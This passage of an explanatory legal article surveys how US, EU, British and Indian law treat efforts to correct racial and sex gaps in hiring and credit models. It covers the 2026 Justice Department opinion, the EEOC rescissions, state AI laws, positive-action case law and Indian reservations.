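- Applicants must prove that the specific practice caused the gap, and must allege facts to support this from the start.
- The employer only has to show that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. The opinion presumes that aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks are related to the job.
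- Applicants must prove that an alternative would work equally well and have a smaller impact. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, they lose.

Under the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, an employer would face little legal risk from using a hiring model with a large racial gap, as long as the model predicted something useful. Correcting the gap would be riskier, because the Office argues that even a neutral rule counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. That argument would threaten reweighing and Bent's neighbourhood method as well as group-specific thresholds.

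The support for this last claim is weak. The Office of Legal Counsel cites, among other authorities, Justice Samuel Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*. In that case, a lower court had upheld a school admissions policy that did not consider individual students' race but that critics said was meant to change the racial balance. The Office of Legal Counsel has stronger support in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court narrowed a similar rule about discriminatory results in voting law, but the Court has not applied that reasoning to Title VII.

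The opinion also does not change the statute. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private lawsuits and state-law claims remain possible, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advises employers that the opinion does not bind courts. Kim and Olatunde Johnson have published a reply defending disparate impact. They argue in the abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), that the government misdescribes how the standard of proof works and misreads the text and purpose of Title VII.

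Three weeks after the opinion, on June 29, the EEOC voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, saying they conflicted with Title VII and later Supreme Court decisions (EEOC, 2026). The guidelines had allowed employers to make voluntary corrections that took race and sex into account if their own analysis showed that a current or planned practice was likely to have an adverse impact.

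The EEOC's rescission of its guidelines weakens Bent's proposal, which relied on them to extend *Weber* and *Johnson* to employers without an existing imbalance. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers can also no longer defend themselves by showing that they followed the guidelines in good faith. But an agency can't overrule the Supreme Court, and J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that *Weber* and *Johnson* still stand. The Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later decisions may have fatally undermined them, but stops short of concluding that they have. An employer that relies on a plan today therefore risks the Court reconsidering them.

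Two other proposals could make biased models harder to detect. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent the White House a plan to rescind its guidelines on hiring practices. Those guidelines, which date from 1978, call for employers whose selection process has an adverse impact to produce evidence that it is valid. ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026) describes the administration's move in July 2026 to end a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of private employers report their workforce demographics each year. Employers could still collect the data, but regulators would have less to compare it with.

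### Credit rules and state AI laws

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race or sex in any part of a credit transaction. Ho and Xiang conclude that the act rules out group-specific thresholds for loans. A bank that reweighted its training records would have a stronger legal position, because it would not use an applicant's race to decide on a loan.

The act makes an exception for special-purpose credit programmes, which let lenders serve groups that would otherwise find it hard to get credit. A bank can use one to offer loans on easier terms to members of such a group without changing the model it uses for everyone else. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed rules that would stop for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programmes. It also proposed removing disparate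 impact from the regulation that implements the act. Together, these changes would reduce the legal pressure on lenders to correct a gap and restrict the main lawful way to do so openly.

Some states have moved in the other direction. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI systems defined "algorithmic discrimination" to include unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment. The definition excluded the use of a system solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. This exemption seems to fit outreach better than selection. Inviting more Black candidates to apply expands the pool, but lowering the cutoff for Black candidates already in it may not. In any case, a state cannot exempt an employer from Title VII.

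In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that criticised the Colorado law by name and created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. According to the order, a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects. This objection assumes the uncorrected results are true. It has some force when the labels are accurate and the groups really differ, but an uncorrected model gives false results if its labels came from a prejudiced committee.

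An Illinois law in force since January 2026 bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected attributes. Employers there would have to be careful with Bent's neighbourhood method, because the law makes no obvious exception for proxies that help a disadvantaged group.

### European Union

European Union law lets member states adopt *positive action* to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to sex, race and other protected attributes. In a series of cases about jobs for women, the EU's Court of Justice has limited how far such measures can go:

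- In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically gave a job to the woman when a man and a woman were equally qualified and women were underrepresented.
- In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because an employer could still choose the man for reasons specific to him.
- In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that preferred a sufficiently qualified woman to a better-qualified man.

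A group-specific threshold resembles the automatic rule in *Kalanke*, and if it selects people with lower scores it also resembles the rule in *Abrahamsson*. Having a person review close cases would help with the first problem. To address the second, an employer could argue that the uncorrected scores don't show who is better qualified. The Court accepted in *Marschall* that employers tend to promote men over equally qualified women because of prejudices and stereotypes. If an employer can show that its evaluators mark women down by 3 points, adding 3 points arguably restores a fair comparison of qualifications instead of overriding it. This argument would not support a larger offset meant to equalise selection rates.

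Data protection law is another obstacle because it treats information about race, religion, health and sexual orientation as especially sensitive. Sex is not on this list, so it is easier to correct for. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes an exception for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit. Their providers may process sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, not share it with others, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

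These conditions suit reweighing, where the provider needs the data only during training, but not group-specific thresholds, which need every new applicant's group for as long as the system is in use. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to organisations that use them, which would let a bank or employer test a model it had bought.

### Britain

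British law allows positive action in hiring mainly as a tie-break. Under section 159 of the Equality Act 2010, an employer may prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or underrepresented group only if that candidate is "as qualified as" the other. The preference must also be a proportionate way to deal with the disadvantage, and the employer can't have a policy of always favouring the group.

The case of Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man who applied to join Cheshire Police, shows how strictly a tribunal may read this. The force treated all 127 candidates who had passed its interview as equally qualified, then gave priority to those from underrepresented groups. In 2019, an employment tribunal ruled this unlawful because some candidates had clearly done better than others. An employer would face the same problem with reject-option classification, which decides every case in its uncertain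 band by group. A much narrower band, based on the real margin of error in the scores, would be easier to defend, but the employer would still have to avoid applying it automatically.

The Equality Act allows employers to treat disabled people more favourably than others, so an offset for disabled candidates, unlike one for other protected groups, doesn't need to meet the tie-break rule.

A provision in British data protection law lets an organisation process sensitive data such as race to monitor equality of opportunity, but not to make decisions about particular people. An employer could therefore rely on it to measure a gap between groups, but would need another legal basis to set a different threshold for each group.

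### India

India's constitution expressly allows the state to reserve places in education and public employment for disadvantaged groups, which American and European courts mostly forbid. When the central government recruits nationally by open competition, it reserves 15% of posts for Scheduled Castes (which include the communities once called untouchable), 7.5% for Scheduled Tribes and 27% for Other Backward Classes. Public institutions also openly use different cutoffs for different groups. In the national entrance exam for medical schools, candidates from these three groups normally qualify at the 40th percentile, while general candidates must reach the 50th.

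The state sets the number of reserved places and lets that number determine the cutoffs, so the gap between the cutoffs can change from year to year. It does not have to estimate how many points anyone lost to discrimination. In principle, candidates from a reserved group who qualify under the general standard without any concession take an open place, leaving the reserved place for someone else.

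The Supreme Court of India has dealt with several problems with a uniform offset, including uneven losses within a group. In *Indra Sawhney* (1992), it held that reservations should not normally exceed 50% of places, and that better-off members of the Other Backward Classes, the "creamy layer", should not benefit. In 2024, it allowed states to divide the Scheduled Castes into subgroups with separate quotas, so that the most disadvantaged communities don't lose out to others in the same category.

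The 50% limit has proved less firm. In 2019, Parliament amended the constitution to allow a further 10% for poorer people outside the existing categories, which brought the total for central government jobs to 59.5%. The Court upheld the amendment in 2022 by three votes to two.
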